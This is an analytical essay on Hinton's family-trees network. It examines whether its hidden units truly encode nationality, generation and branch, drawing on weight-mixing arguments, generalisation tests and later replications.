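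Lampinen and colleagues' main network had four hidden units, so it could have learned each alphabet separately. It still extracted shared structure in about 75% of runs, as measured by how strongly one alphabet's input pattern drives the other's outputs. They traced this to an early stage of learning. After about 140 passes through the data, the network knew which outputs belonged to which alphabet, but still output 0.5 for both D and S whether the input was R or L. Because of its random starting weights, a hidden unit is likely to respond slightly differently to the two letters within each alphabet. If it happens to respond positively to both R and ρ and negatively to both L and λ, the errors for the Latin letters raise its weight to D and lower its weight to S, and the errors for the Greek letters do the same for δ and σ, so the unit comes to serve both alphabets.

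An R now also disturbs the Greek outputs slightly, but the gain outweighs this at first. With D and S both at 0.5 and targets of 1 and 0, the squared error is 0.5. If they move to 0.6 and 0.4 while the two Greek outputs move by 0.1 each, it falls to 0.34. To reach zero error, a linear network has to remove the disturbance later, and it loses the shared structure in the process. A network with a rectifier can keep the shared structure by pushing the unwanted outputs below zero. Lampinen and colleagues note that other nonlinear functions allow the same solution. Hinton's logistic outputs should allow it too, because any strongly negative total gives an activity near 0.

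They then trained 100 networks on the family trees, each from different starting weights. They made sharing harder by giving the Italian relationships their own inputs, as if "uncle" and "zio" were unrelated words, whereas Hinton had used the same 12 inputs for both families. They also used one hidden layer of 12 units instead of his three layers. For each mode of the mapping into the hidden layer, they compared the weights for the English people with those for the corresponding Italians. They counted the mode as shared if the match was closer than in 95% of 1,000 random rearrangements.

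The median network had four shared modes, and every network had at least one. By chance, more than half of the networks should have had none. The experimenters also tested a second match between the trees, which flips one from left to right and swaps the sexes, so that Christopher corresponds to Francesca. The network's inputs did not indicate which match was intended, because "father" and "padre" were entered as different words. Counting either match, the median network had six shared modes and every network had at least three.

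This is good evidence that the sharing of structure between the families was not peculiar to Hinton's network, since it appeared every time in a version that gave it less help. It is weaker evidence about the particular features Hinton named, because Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a mode treated the two families alike and did not report how many modes stood for generation or branch. They mentioned that modes for the sex of the answer often appeared, which agrees with the relation unit Hinton described. They looked for modes instead of readable units because SVD finds components that are spread over several units. They wrote that, in general, no hidden unit will respond only to the analogy.

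### Mixing units and unmixing them

Suppose that two person units carry nationality and generation cleanly, and that two others, U and V, carry mixtures of them. The activities in this table are invented:

| People | Nationality unit | Generation unit | Unit U | Unit V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, oldest | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| English, middle | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| English, youngest | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
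| Italian, oldest | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Italian, middle | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Italian, youngest | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Unit U has no ordinary name, since it gives English grandchildren and Italian grandparents the same activity. But U and V together carry the same information as the clean pair. Adding them recovers nationality, and subtracting V from U recovers generation, apart from a constant and a change of scale. If a central unit has weights $p$ and $q$ on the clean pair, it receives exactly the same total from U and V with weights of $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$ and an adjusted bias. Every output is then the same, with no change to the rest of the network. The mixture is a 45-degree rotation of the two activities, and other angles would work as well.

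Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give the general form of this argument for networks with one layer of linear hidden units, whose activity is simply their total input. If $W_1$ holds the weights into the hidden layer and $W_2$ the weights out of it, then for any mixture $Q$ that can be undone,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1$$

The hidden activities can change without changing the outputs. In one demonstration of how much freedom this leaves, the weights were chosen so that the hidden patterns for a set of items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant, while the network still performed its task perfectly.

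Small weights remove some of this freedom. Braun and colleagues considered the solutions to a task that have the smallest sum of squared weights, the quantity that weight decay keeps down. In these solutions, the training data completely determine how similar any two items' patterns are, so the elephant is no longer possible. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) reports the same result for linear networks that start from small random weights. Two such networks trained on the same data end up with identical similarities. But the patterns can still rotate freely, because a rotation does not change the sum of squares. In a linear network, then, small weights could explain why two people with nearly the same answers, such as Colin and Charlotte, have similar patterns, but not why a feature sits on one unit instead of being spread over all six.

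### What the logistic function changes

Hinton's units apply a nonlinear logistic function to their total input. In most networks this would prevent exact mixing, because the function transforms each unit's total separately and the next layer cannot undo it. His person units are an exception because their input is one-hot. Each person has a separate weight to each unit, so the weights can be set to produce any table of activities between 0 and 1. His network can therefore produce U and V exactly, and the logistic function does not determine a feature's direction.

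The logistic function does affect how large the weights must be. Activities have to stay between 0 and 1, so there isn't always room to rotate them. If the clean units had levels of 0.9 and 0.1, the same rotation would require an activity of about 1.07 for the English grandparents. The mixed activities would have to shrink to fit, and the weights above would have to grow to compensate. Extreme activities also require disproportionately large weights. Without a bias, an activity of 0.78 takes a weight of about 1.28, while 0.90 takes 2.20.

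In the example, the clean pair's nationality unit has a moderate activity for everybody, while U and V have extreme activities for some people and 0.5 for others. Over all 24 people, the squared weights into the clean pair total about 59, compared with 75 for the mixed pair. The squared weights into the central layer have the same total in both cases. Weight decay therefore favors the clean pair, because its incoming total is about a fifth smaller, which is a modest reason for features to settle on single units.

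This reason weakens as the activities approach 0.5, where the logistic curve is almost straight. Hinton's starting weights, between −0.3 and +0.3, give activities of about 0.43 to 0.57 if there is no bias. Early in training, one direction therefore works practically as well as another, and a feature may start to form along a direction set by the random starting weights. The advantage of single units grows only as the weights grow. The example also assumes that the two features vary independently. That is true of nationality and generation but not of generation and branch, because the grandchildren belong to both branches.

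Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove a stronger result under different conditions. They consider units whose activity can't fall below zero, with a penalty on high activity. Suppose two independent features each range from −1 to 1. A unit that carries one of them needs a constant of 1 added to its activity to keep it from going negative. A unit that carries 0.8 times one feature minus 0.6 times the other varies just as much, but its lowest value is −1.4, so it needs a constant of 1.4 and is more active on average. The code with the smallest penalty therefore gives each unit at most one feature.

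The theorem applies to activities that are linear in the features. A later footnote corrects an extended version of the theorem, whose published statement omitted assumptions it needs. In simulations with six independent features and one hidden layer of linear units, Whittington and colleagues found one feature per unit only when the network had all three constraints: no negative activities, a penalty on activity and a penalty on large weights.

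Hinton's network meets two of the three conditions. Its activities can't be negative and weight decay penalises large weights, but nothing penalises activity. A logistic unit whose weights have all decayed to zero still has an activity of 0.5, so decay pulls the units towards 0.5 instead of zero. The theorem makes it plausible that readable units can come from simple constraints, but it doesn't predict them for this network.

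### What weight decay does to readability

Weight decay makes the units easier to read in one respect, as Hinton intended. The random starting weights give every unit some accidental response to nationality, and decay shrinks that response where it is useless. Melz (1992), in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy*, trained the network without decay and called the resulting person patterns "fairly sloppy".

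Decay can also spread a feature out. Hinton traced the half-sized duplicate units mentioned earlier to the form of the penalty. It depends on squares, so one weight of $w$ costs $w^2$, but two weights of $w/2$ cost only

$$\left(\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2=\tfrac{w^2}{2}$$

Splitting a feature across units lowers the penalty on squared weights only if two half-sized weights have the same effect as one full-sized weight. But a feature passes through weights into a unit and weights out of it. In a linear network, halving both leaves a quarter of the effect, so replacing the original unit takes four copies with half-sized weights. Whittington and colleagues point out that these four copies incur exactly the same penalty as the one unit.

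Logistic units restore part of the reduction in squared weights that comes from splitting a feature between two units. An incoming weight of 2.2 raises a unit's activity from 0.5 to 0.90, a change of 0.40. Half that weight raises it to 0.75, a change of 0.25, which is well over half the original change. Two units with half the incoming weight can therefore match the original if their outgoing weights are 80% as large. The sum of squared incoming weights falls by half, while the sum of squared outgoing weights rises by only 28%. If the two sums were about equal to begin with, their total is smaller for the pair than for the single unit, so Hinton's explanation holds for his network, though the reduction is smaller than his formula suggests.

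Duplicating a feature doesn't make a unit harder to name. Two half-strength nationality units would each show a clean contrast between the top and bottom rows of the diagram, so an observer would name both. But duplication uses up units, which in a layer of six limits how many other features can have a unit to themselves. Units are harder to name when they mix features, and weight decay discourages mixing only mildly, through the effect of the logistic curve.

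A penalty that favoured a few large weights over many moderate ones would have been more effective at producing interpretable units. Hinton's training procedure instead shrank every weight by the same percentage, which makes weights small without favouring a few large ones. McClelland and colleagues showed the effect of a stricter limit when they applied SVD to people's ratings of 50 mammals on 85 properties. The resulting dimensions were not easy to interpret. When they allowed each dimension to use only three properties, the new dimensions separated aquatic from land animals, predators from prey, and large animals from small ones, and a fourth mainly picked out the primates. The strongest of the original dimensions was a mixture of these.

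## Did the network generalise, and does that confirm the names?

Besides the weights, Hinton had evidence from four facts that he had kept out of training. He trained two networks from different random starting weights and tested each on these facts. One got all four right and the other got three. An answer counted as correct if the output unit for the right person was above 0.5 and every other output unit was below 0.5. This was more lenient than the training standard of 0.8 and 0.2, and the right answers stood out less sharply than on the training questions.

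Seven correct answers out of eight are very unlikely to be luck, because each requires all 24 output units to be on the correct side of 0.5. But eight answers are too few to tell how often the network would succeed on other questions. An exact 95% confidence interval for seven successes in eight independent trials runs from about 47% to 99.7%, and these trials were probably not independent. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), a critique of networks of this type, says that both runs used the same 100 training facts. If so, the eight answers cover only four questions. Hinton's text does not list the four or explain how he chose them.

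The choice matters because some questions are much easier than others. The rules for nationality, generation and sex, described earlier, determine 14 of the 52 answers in each tree and leave two or three candidates for each of the others. Someone who applied those rules and then guessed among the candidates would be right about 55% of the time, which is inside the confidence interval, and would get at least seven out of eight about 6% of the time. The score is good evidence that the network had learned more than a list of separate facts, but weak evidence about how much more.

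### What a new question requires

Hinton argued that any procedure relying on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would generalise very badly to the held-out facts. Suppose "Colin has-father James" was one of them. During training, Colin's input unit is never on when James is the right answer, but it is on for Victoria, Arthur, Charles, Margaret, Jennifer and Charlotte. The relationship doesn't help much either, because within the English family "has-father" occurs twice with Christopher, twice with Andrew and only once with James, in the question about Charlotte. A simple tally of pairings would therefore rank James behind both grandfathers. To answer correctly, a network has to combine the person and the relationship.

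This excludes one explanation of the score but leaves another that doesn't require a separate feature for generation or branch. Colin and Charlotte have the same mother, uncles and aunts, so training tends to give them similar patterns. If the patterns are close enough, the network will name the father it learned for Charlotte when asked for Colin's. For 36 of the 52 questions in each tree, the same question about someone else in the family has the same answer, so the network could often succeed by using such similarities.

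The exceptions are the ten questions about husbands and wives and the six about brothers and sisters. For these, the closest parallel is in the other tree. For example, "Lucia has-husband Marco" corresponds to "Victoria has-husband James". To use the parallel, the network has to combine Lucia's position in the family with Victoria's nationality.

Hinton's test results suggest that the network shared structure between the trees. In each of the four cases he shows, the network had a slight tendency to activate the corresponding person in the other family. In the illustration, Marco's output unit would come on slightly along with James's. We would expect this if the two families shared most of their features and the network had to use another feature to distinguish them. But this would happen whether nationality had its own unit or was spread over all six.

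### Similar scores without the named units

Quinlan showed in 1990 that a system can do well on this test without any features of people. The system, FOIL, learns logical rules from examples. It builds each rule by adding conditions that help separate the true cases from the false ones. The rules contain variables in place of particular people, so they can express regularities such as the one about mothers, husbands and fathers quoted earlier.

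In each of 20 trials, Quinlan gave FOIL a different random selection of 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. Like Hinton, he counted an answer as correct only if all 24 yes-or-no outputs were right. FOIL answered 78 of the 80 test questions correctly. Quinlan pointed out that this was better than the network's seven out of eight, but eight answers are too few to rank the two methods. If both had the same underlying success rate and made three errors between them, at least one error would fall among the network's eight answers about a quarter of the time.

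FOIL received only the twelve relationships and the people they connect. It had no symbol for nationality, generation or branch, but it still answered almost all the new questions. Correct answers to new questions are therefore not enough to show that a system represents those three properties.

A test score depends only on a network's outputs. As in the earlier example of units U and V, a network can mix two features across two units without changing its outputs on either trained or held-out questions. A network with readable units and one with mixed units could therefore both score four out of four, with identical activities on all 24 output units.

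Rumelhart and colleagues claimed that the network answered the held-out questions correctly because its hidden features captured the underlying structure. This is plausible if "features" includes directions spread over several units, because the network had to capture some structure to do as well as it did. But the score doesn't support the narrower claim that unit 1 supplied the nationality and unit 2 the generation. The three named features also don't determine the answers to eight of the 104 questions, including who Victoria's husband is, so the network must use something else to answer those correctly.

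### What changing a unit would show

A more direct test would be to change a named unit in the trained network and see which answers change. Hinton's paper reports no such test. The names are based on the weights into the person units, which show when a unit is active but not how the rest of the network uses its activity.

An experimenter could hold unit 1's activity at the same value for all 24 people, change nothing else and run all 104 questions again. If the unit supplies the nationality, the network should confuse corresponding English and Italian people. When asked for Colin's father, it might activate both James and Marco, or neither strongly enough. It should still favour men of the middle generation. If it activated Charlotte instead, the unit would be doing more than supplying nationality.

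The experimenter would need to choose the unit's fixed value carefully. The Italians' negative weights may already bring its activity close to zero. If so, setting it to zero would send the upper layers the Italian signal for everyone. The network would get the English questions wrong while its Italian answers hardly changed, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it uses the unit only for the English family. A value halfway between the English and Italian levels would be a fairer way to remove the distinction.

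Swapping unit 1's value would be a stricter test than removing it. The experimenter would ask for Colin's father but give unit 1 the activity it has for Alfonso. If unit 1 alone carries nationality, the answer should change completely from James to Marco. If James stays active, other units must also carry information about nationality. Giving Colin a grandparent's value on unit 2 would be harder to interpret, because grandparents in the trees have no fathers and the network never learned an answer for that combination.

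Finding no effect would not prove that a name is wrong, because weight decay can split one job between two similar units, as Hinton noted, and the second might make up for the loss of the first. A clear effect would show that the network uses the unit, but might not show which of two names is right if both group the people in almost the same way. For unit 6, "branch of the family" and "Andrew and Christine's household" differ mainly in where they place the grandchildren, so an experimenter would have to look specifically at questions about Colin and Charlotte.

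Linking the unit to generalisation would also be difficult with only four held-out questions. Researchers would have to train many networks, leaving out different facts each time, and then change the same sort of unit in each. Otherwise the test would mostly measure the network's recall of its training facts.

### The Stripes and the Solids

Thibodeau, Flusberg and colleagues later repeated the test for a single new fact under varied conditions. They reported seven simulations in *On the Emergence of Analogical Inference* (2011) and extended the series to twelve in *An emergent approach to analogical inference* (2013). They were arguing against the view that analogy requires explicit symbols and a special mechanism for matching one domain to another.

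The networks learned about two families, the Stripes and the Solids, each with a mother, a father, a daughter, a son and a dog. The design was similar to Hinton's, with six hidden units that received the family member's identity and 16 more that combined this with the relationship. But the task gave the networks more help, because besides kinship they learned facts such as that both mothers are human adults with grey hair. Members of different families therefore often shared some correct outputs, whereas Hinton's two families shared none.

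In each of the first nine simulations, the experimenters left out who walks the Solids' dog. In the basic version, the Stripes' daughter owned and walked their dog, and the Solids' daughter owned theirs. The experimenters ran each version ten times from different starting weights, with 10,000 passes through the data per run. The table gives the main results. Its last column is a paired t statistic, which is larger when the difference between two average activities is large compared with its variation across runs.

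| What the experimenters changed | More active output | Less active output | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | Solids' daughter | Stripes' daughter | 7.75 |
| No Stripes at all | Solids' dog | Solids' daughter | 5.61 |
| Stripes' son owns and walks their dog | Solids' daughter | Stripes' son | 2.58 |
| As above, and the Stripes have an extra son | Solids' daughter | Stripes' son | 4.28 |
| Son walks; input describes appearance | Solids' daughter | Stripes' son | 6.05 |
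| Son walks; no outputs in common | Solids' daughter | Stripes' son | 3.58 |
| Four families, each with a different walker | Solids' daughter | Dashes' mother | 7.37 |
| As above, with no "pet of" facts and more possessions | Solids' daughter | Dashes' mother | 2.20 |

The most informative early version is the one in which the Stripes' son walks the dog. A network that only matched sons with sons would produce the Solids' son, but the output for the Solids' daughter was more active, as it should be if the owner walks the dog. The networks favoured the Stripes' son early in training and the Solids' daughter later. The version with no common outputs rules out another explanation, that the networks matched the families through shared features such as grey hair.

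The control with no Stripes is weaker than it looks. It was meant to show that the Solids' own facts were not enough, and without the Stripes the networks' output was that the dog walked itself. But the published list of training facts uses "walked by" only once for each family, so once the experimenters removed the Stripes and held out the Solids' fact, the networks had no training on "walked by". They could hardly have produced the right answer, whatever they had learned about owners and dogs.

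The networks may also have treated "walked by" as equivalent to "pet of", since both lead from the dog to the same person. Thibodeau and colleagues were "not entirely opposed" to this reading, but they removed the "pet of" facts and gave the families other things to own, such as houses, toys and a robot. The networks still favoured the Solids' daughter, though by a much less consistent margin.

These results are average activities and don't show how many runs gave the right answer. A t of 2.58 from ten runs means the average difference was only about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, about one run in five would favour the wrong person. Hinton's criterion, which requires the right unit to be above 0.5 and the others below, would be a harder test.

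The simulations support the view that networks like Hinton's can apply a regularity from one family to another, but they don't show whether single units encode it. Thibodeau and colleagues compared whole patterns over the six units and found that people with the same role in different families had developed similar patterns. They also suggested that an efficient code would use one dimension to separate the families and the others for what the families share, and cited Hinton's network as an example. But a dimension can be any direction in the space defined by the six units, and they did not report whether the one separating the families lined up with a single unit.

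### People the network has never met

In all these tests, the people appear in the training facts and only the question about them is new. Marcus asked whether the network could apply a relationship to someone who did not appear in training. He defined an input as inside a network's training space if each of its values occurs in training, even if the combination is new, and as outside it otherwise. Hinton's held-out facts are inside the space because their people and relationships, such as Colin and "has-father", occur in other facts used for training. Marcus therefore did not dispute the seven correct answers.

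He illustrated the limit with a network that had to copy ten binary digits from its input to its output. He trained it only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0. When he then gave it ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate or adding hidden units and layers did not help. The last input unit was always at 0 in training, so its weights never changed, just as the weights from Colin's input unit do not change during questions about other people. The outputs have a similar problem, because what one output unit learns does not alter the weights into another.

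Marcus applied this to the family trees. A new person needs a new input unit, so what the network has learned about its 24 people won't extend to a new family. A human who hears that Abel is Cain's sibling can infer that Cain is Abel's sibling, but the network learns the two facts separately. "Sibling" isn't one of Hinton's twelve relationships, but the point also holds for "brother" and "sister".

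With Hinton's training settings, the network would learn very little about a person who never appeared in training. Suppose it had a 25th person input that was never on in training. The input's six weights would receive no error signal, and weight decay would shrink them to at most about 0.015. Turning on that input would then produce almost the same pattern in the six units as their biases produce alone, and the same would be true for any other newcomer. If the newcomer also had an output unit, that unit would have been trained to stay off for every question.

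Elman replied in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* that this kind of failure is harmless. He compared it to biological perception. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes fail to develop cells that respond to them, and people cannot see infrared light. He thought it mattered more whether a network can use a familiar item in a new way. To test this, he trained a network to predict the next word in simple sentences, using 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never a direct object. After 10,000 training steps, the network still predicted "boy" as a possible object of "talks to", because it had learned that "boy" behaves like "girl" and other words for people.

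Elman did not discuss the family trees, but his test resembles Hinton's in using a known item in a combination absent from training. He also explained the result by the similarity of whole patterns. When he continued training, however, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object because that prediction was repeatedly wrong. Hinton's networks had no such direct evidence against the held-out answers, because he left those questions out of training.

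In *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, Hadley (2001) agreed with Marcus's conclusion about human thinking but not with his argument. One of Marcus's examples was that people who read "a rose is a rose" can complete "a blicket is a ..." although "blicket" is a new word. Hadley objected that its letters and sounds are all familiar, so the word may not be outside a human reader's training space. He thought people solve such puzzles by combining skills they already have, because they do so in seconds, which is too fast for the brain to train a new network. His objection does not apply to the family-trees network, because its one-hot input gives a new person no familiar parts.

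Marcus's limit affects what "generation" can mean as a name for unit 2. The unit sorts 24 particular people, and the network cannot work out the generation of a 25th without some facts about that person. In an example Hinton described, the network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to represent her as old, and then predicts that her husband is old too. He reported no experiment with this example. One could test the name by adding Jane to the trained network, keeping all the old weights fixed and training only her six new ones on a few facts. If unit 2 then had the same activity for her as for the other grandparents, the name would have led to a correct prediction about a person who wasn't used to choose it.

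## What did later reruns of the task find?

Researchers kept training networks on the family trees for decades, to study analogy, to teach a course or to rebuild an old experiment on a laptop. Most of them changed Hinton's learning rule, units or trees, so few of them simply repeated his experiment. Two people trained the network by backpropagation much as he described, but they mainly reported how long the runs took.

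### Fifteen thousand sweeps

With Hinton's settings, Melz needed about 15,000 sweeps, averaged over four runs, to bring the total error below 1.0, whereas the 1986 paper gives 1,500. A network could meet this criterion with one question entirely wrong, because a correct answer whose output unit stays at 0 adds only 0.64 to the error. Hinton told Melz in 1992 that the published training times were probably wrong. Blank also retrained Hinton's network and found that it took closer to 15,000 sweeps. He reported this in a footnote to *Learning to See Analogies* (1997), his doctoral dissertation about a network that learns analogies from examples, but gave no test scores or unit readings for his copy.

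Neither explained the mistake. A missing zero would account for the 1,500, but the 1986 paper also gives 573 sweeps for training without weight decay. Melz did not say whether his four runs used decay, so it is unclear which of the two figures they correct.

The correction does not weaken Hinton's interpretation of the weights. Over 15,000 sweeps, his weight decay would shrink a useless weight to less than a trillionth of its starting size, instead of about a twentieth with the uncorrected number of sweeps. If the network really trained for that long, anything left of the random starting weights would be too small to see in his diagram.

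cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026), a catalogue of 53 learning problems from Hinton's papers, rebuilt to run on a laptop, includes the family trees. When cybertronai tried logistic hidden units, the weights into the person units hardly moved from their random starting values. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 0.25, so an error signal passing back through four layers of such units shrinks to at most about 0.004 of its size ($0.25^4$), before the weights along the way change it further. cybertronai therefore used other units in the rerun and asked why the original had trained at all.

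Melz and Blank both got the network to learn, although the shrinking signal is a good reason to expect slow learning. The rerun also raised the possibility that Hinton had used a much larger learning rate, or had not averaged the error over all the facts. Hinton's paper partly answers this, because he summed the derivatives over the 100 facts instead of averaging them. A learning rate of 0.01 on the sum is equivalent to a rate of 1 on the average, so someone who copied the 0.01 but averaged the derivatives would take steps a hundred times too small.

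### Held-out facts, with and without weight decay

For his main experiments, Melz switched to quickprop, a faster variant of backpropagation. Quickprop assumes that the error follows a parabola as a weight changes, and moves the weight straight to the estimated lowest point instead of taking small steps downhill. This cut training to about 500 sweeps. Melz expected the two methods to produce similar internal patterns, since both reduce the same error, but he did not check.

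Melz trained each network on all 52 English facts and withheld a random selection of the Italian ones. A network that had used the match between the trees should be able to infer the missing Italian facts from the English family. Melz noted that success would not prove the network had used the match, because it might have learned a general rule instead, such as that someone's sister is a woman of about the same age. But he thought failure would show that it was not using analogy.

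Without weight decay, the network learned all its training facts but failed all four held-out ones. With weight decay, it got three of the same four right. The proposed explanation concerns the six units just below the output, which represent the answer. Without decay, these units had a different pattern for each question whose answer was Emilio. The output layer had to learn to map several scattered patterns to Emilio, and a new question could easily produce another pattern that it had not learned to map. With decay, the patterns for the same answer lay close together.

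Weight decay therefore did more than make the diagram easier to read, and the improvement came at the opposite end of the network from the person units that Hinton named. When Melz increased the decay further, however, the network did worse on both the training facts and the held-out ones.

Melz also tried to make the network use the analogy directly. A separate program, ACME, compared the two sets of facts and matched each English person with an Italian. Melz then forced the two people in each pair to have equal weights to five of the six person units. When a question about Colin changed his five weights, those of Alfonso, his Italian counterpart, changed by the same amount. In Hinton's network, no single question affects both people's weights. The sixth unit had to distinguish the families, so Melz fixed its weights at +10 from every English person and −10 from every Italian throughout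 training. He tied the weights into the output units in a similar way.

This network answered all four held-out questions without weight decay. The result shows that one unit for nationality and five shared ones are a good basis for carrying facts from one family to the other. Because Melz had put the perfect nationality unit there, the result can't show that training would arrive at such an arrangement unaided.

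Melz repeated the comparison with 13 and then 26 of the 52 Italian facts held out. The basic network recovered almost none of them. Weight decay and the tied weights each helped a good deal, though less when more facts were held out. With both together, the network recovered nearly all the held-out facts, even when trained on only half the Italian facts. Melz seems to have trained only one network per condition, and one of the basic networks still got two training facts wrong when he stopped it after 4,000 sweeps. But the larger tests make it less likely that the first result was due to the particular four questions used.

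### A different family tree

The 2026 rerun has more runs but is harder to compare, partly because cybertronai changed the family. In its tree, Margaret is a daughter of Andrew and Christine, and she and Arthur are the parents of Colin and Charlotte. James and Charles marry into the family. Andrew now has two daughters and no son, and each family has 50 answerable questions instead of 52.

This is why the rerun has 100 questions where Hinton had 104. Hinton's tree gives 112 triples, the same number as cybertronai's, but cybertronai compared its triples with Hinton's 104 questions and attributed the difference to which uncles count.

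The change affects what a network has to learn. In Hinton's tree, Andrew's children, James and Jennifer, can share a pattern in the person units. In the altered tree, his children are two sisters with different husbands, so the network has to tell them apart. Two of the four facts that cybertronai held out in its main run do not exist in Hinton's families. One is the identity of Gina's mother, but Hinton's Italian tree does not include Gina's parents. The other is that Charlotte is James's niece, but in Hinton's tree she is his daughter.

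The rerun kept the original numbers of units but used tanh hidden units, whose activity ranges from −1 to 1 and which pass back a stronger error signal. Its output layer used softmax, which turns the 24 outputs into shares that add up to 1. It used no weight decay. Of ten networks with different seeds, six learned all 96 training facts within 10,000 sweeps, and the other four stalled at between 30% and 90%. On average, the ten networks got 1.9 of their four held-out facts right. Three networks got three right, and none got all four.

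The table shows how differently the three experimenters tested their networks.

| Experiment | Weight decay | Facts held out | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, two runs | Yes | Four, selection not described | Right units above 0.5, all others below | 4 and 3 of 4 |
| 1992, basic network | No | Four Italian facts, at random | Right units above 0.6, all others below 0.4 | 0 of 4 |
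| 1992, weight decay | Yes | The same four | The same | 3 of 4 |
| 1992, tied weights | No | The same four | The same | 4 of 4 |
| 2026, ten seeds | No | Four from either family, at random for each seed | Highest output is a correct answer | 1.9 of 4 on average |

cybertronai called its average a faithful match to the original, which it credited with two out of four on a hand-picked test. But the 1986 paper reports four and three, and does not say that Hinton picked the questions by hand.

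An average of 1.9 is low for such a lenient criterion. The strategy described earlier, of applying the rules for nationality, generation and sex and then guessing, would be right on 60% of the questions in the altered tree, or 2.4 out of four. This figure is higher than for Hinton's tree mainly because naming one of two correct answers is enough. The 1.9 average includes the four networks that never learned their training facts. The six that did may have done better, but cybertronai gave no separate score for them.

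If you leave out the network with tied weights, the three runs with weight decay got 10 of 12 held-out facts right, and the eleven without it got about 19 of 44. This isn't a fair test of weight decay, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Of the three, only Melz's changed the decay and nothing else. Still, a rerun without decay probably shouldn't count as evidence against Hinton's scores.

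### Was the network using the other family?

Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012), in *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, objected that Hinton's test questions were unsuitable and that he had no control condition to show that the network was drawing analogies between the families. The second objection is serious because a network could often succeed by using similarities within one family, so even a high score would not show how the network got it. Varona-Moya and Cobos ran simulations that addressed both objections, and concluded that the results supported Hinton's view more strongly than his own test had.

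Blank approached the same question with a different network, Analogator. He removed the names of the relationships and paired facts that shared a relationship. In one example, he gave the network Victoria and Penelope with Victoria marked, then Angela and Pierro, and it had to mark Angela, because Victoria is Penelope's daughter and Angela is Pierro's. The 104 facts give 1,008 such pairs. He trained the network on all but eight, and it got the other eight right.

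But most of those pairs had shown Analogator how to match one family with the other. When Blank left out every pair that combined an English fact with an Italian one, the network could not do the task. He then used six smaller families and trained it on pairs that combined different families, but never the first with the last. It got 88.5% of the 104 missing pairs right, where guessing would give 2.8%. Blank described this as about the same level as Hinton's network. The percentages are similar, but the tasks differed because Analogator had seen many solved analogies between other families and Hinton's network had seen none.

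Blank thought the shared relationship names made Hinton's task easier, since "father" meant the same thing in both families. They probably did help, but Lampinen and colleagues gave the two families separate relationship inputs, and their networks still developed shared structure. Even when the two families have unrelated relationship names, those names identify which facts within a family are of the same kind, which Blank's network had to learn from the pairs.

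### What turned up in the person units

These experiments give limited evidence about the person units. In his basic network, Melz found that the patterns loosely separated the English from the Italians but had no clear structure within each family. He plotted the patterns along their first two principal components, the directions in which they vary most, so his plots do not show what any single unit did. In the network with tied weights, he constructed the nationality unit himself. For the network with weight decay alone, the closest to Hinton's, he plotted the patterns for the answers but not those for the people in the questions.

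cybertronai did describe individual units, in the network from seed 6, one of the three with the best test scores. It reported that units 0, 1 and 4 cleanly separate the English from the Italians. Unit 2 is positive for the grandchildren and negative for the grandparents, and unit 3 has the opposite pattern. Units 1, 4 and 5 separate the two branches, with the men who married in at a third level.

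All three of Hinton's features therefore appear, but not with one unit each, and units 1 and 4 are each listed for two features. cybertronai also remarked that single units do not encode the features separately. This and its description of clean nationality units can both be true of the same unit, though they seem to conflict. Suppose a unit's activity is −0.9 for one English branch and −0.4 for the other, and 0.4 and 0.9 for the two Italian branches. Its sign gives the nationality of all 24 people correctly, so it could be called a nationality unit, but its activity also depends on branch.

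Unit 0, however, appears only on the list for nationality. If it ignores the other features, it is much like Hinton's unit 1, and the remark about single units is too broad. The descriptions come from looking at bar charts, so it is hard to say more. cybertronai suggested measuring how well a weighted sum of the six activities predicts each feature, but had not done so.

This network's only mistake on its held-out facts is consistent with this pattern. It gave Maria instead of Francesca as Gina's mother. Both are Italian women of the oldest generation, so only the branch was wrong. (cybertronai calls Maria Gina's grandmother, but in its tree Maria is Gina's mother-in-law.) One answer is weak evidence, but branch is also the feature with the least regular connection between question and answer in Hinton's original tree.

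Another replication, jerryy33's undated code repository *Learning by back-propagating*, rebuilds both tasks from the *Nature* letter and found less. jerryy33 reported units for nationality and "noisy" units for generation, but did not mention branch in the summary. Some of the other weights were hard to interpret, and some neurons responded to several different concepts, which jerryy33 compared with the difficulty of interpreting modern networks. jerryy33 does not give test scores or state how many networks this description covers, so we can't tell whether branch was absent or just harder to see.

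In both reruns, someone who already knew Hinton's three labels looked for them. Nationality was the easiest to find, as expected, since keeping track of it helps the network answer every question in the training set.

### Plots of a whole layer

*family_trees* (2023), a simulation for a textbook on computational cognitive neuroscience, uses a network that combines learning from errors with Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between units that are active together. The network's connections run in both directions, and its units compete, so only some can be active at once. It learns the task in 20 to 50 sweeps, but with Hebbian learning alone it typically gets only about a quarter of the answers right. The simulation does not ask students to name units.

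Students compare the patterns for all the questions at once. In the central layer, questions about the same relationship have similar patterns. One principal component can show the relative age that a relationship implies, and another can separate male relatives from female ones. When students sort the same patterns by the person in the question, people in similar places in the tree tend to be close together, but the exercise describes this result as "not totally systematic".

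Unlike the other reruns, the exercise also includes a control in which students repeat the analysis on an untrained network with random weights. They still find a fair amount of structure. The reason given is that the questions overlap. For example, two questions about someone's aunt switch on the same relationship input, which makes their patterns in the central layer more alike whatever the weights are. A tidy plot of the central layer is therefore weak evidence of learning unless it is clearly tidier than the plot for the untrained network.

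This mistake is less likely with Hinton's person units. The one-hot input codes for any two people are equally similar, so if similar people have similar patterns in these units, the similarity must come from training.

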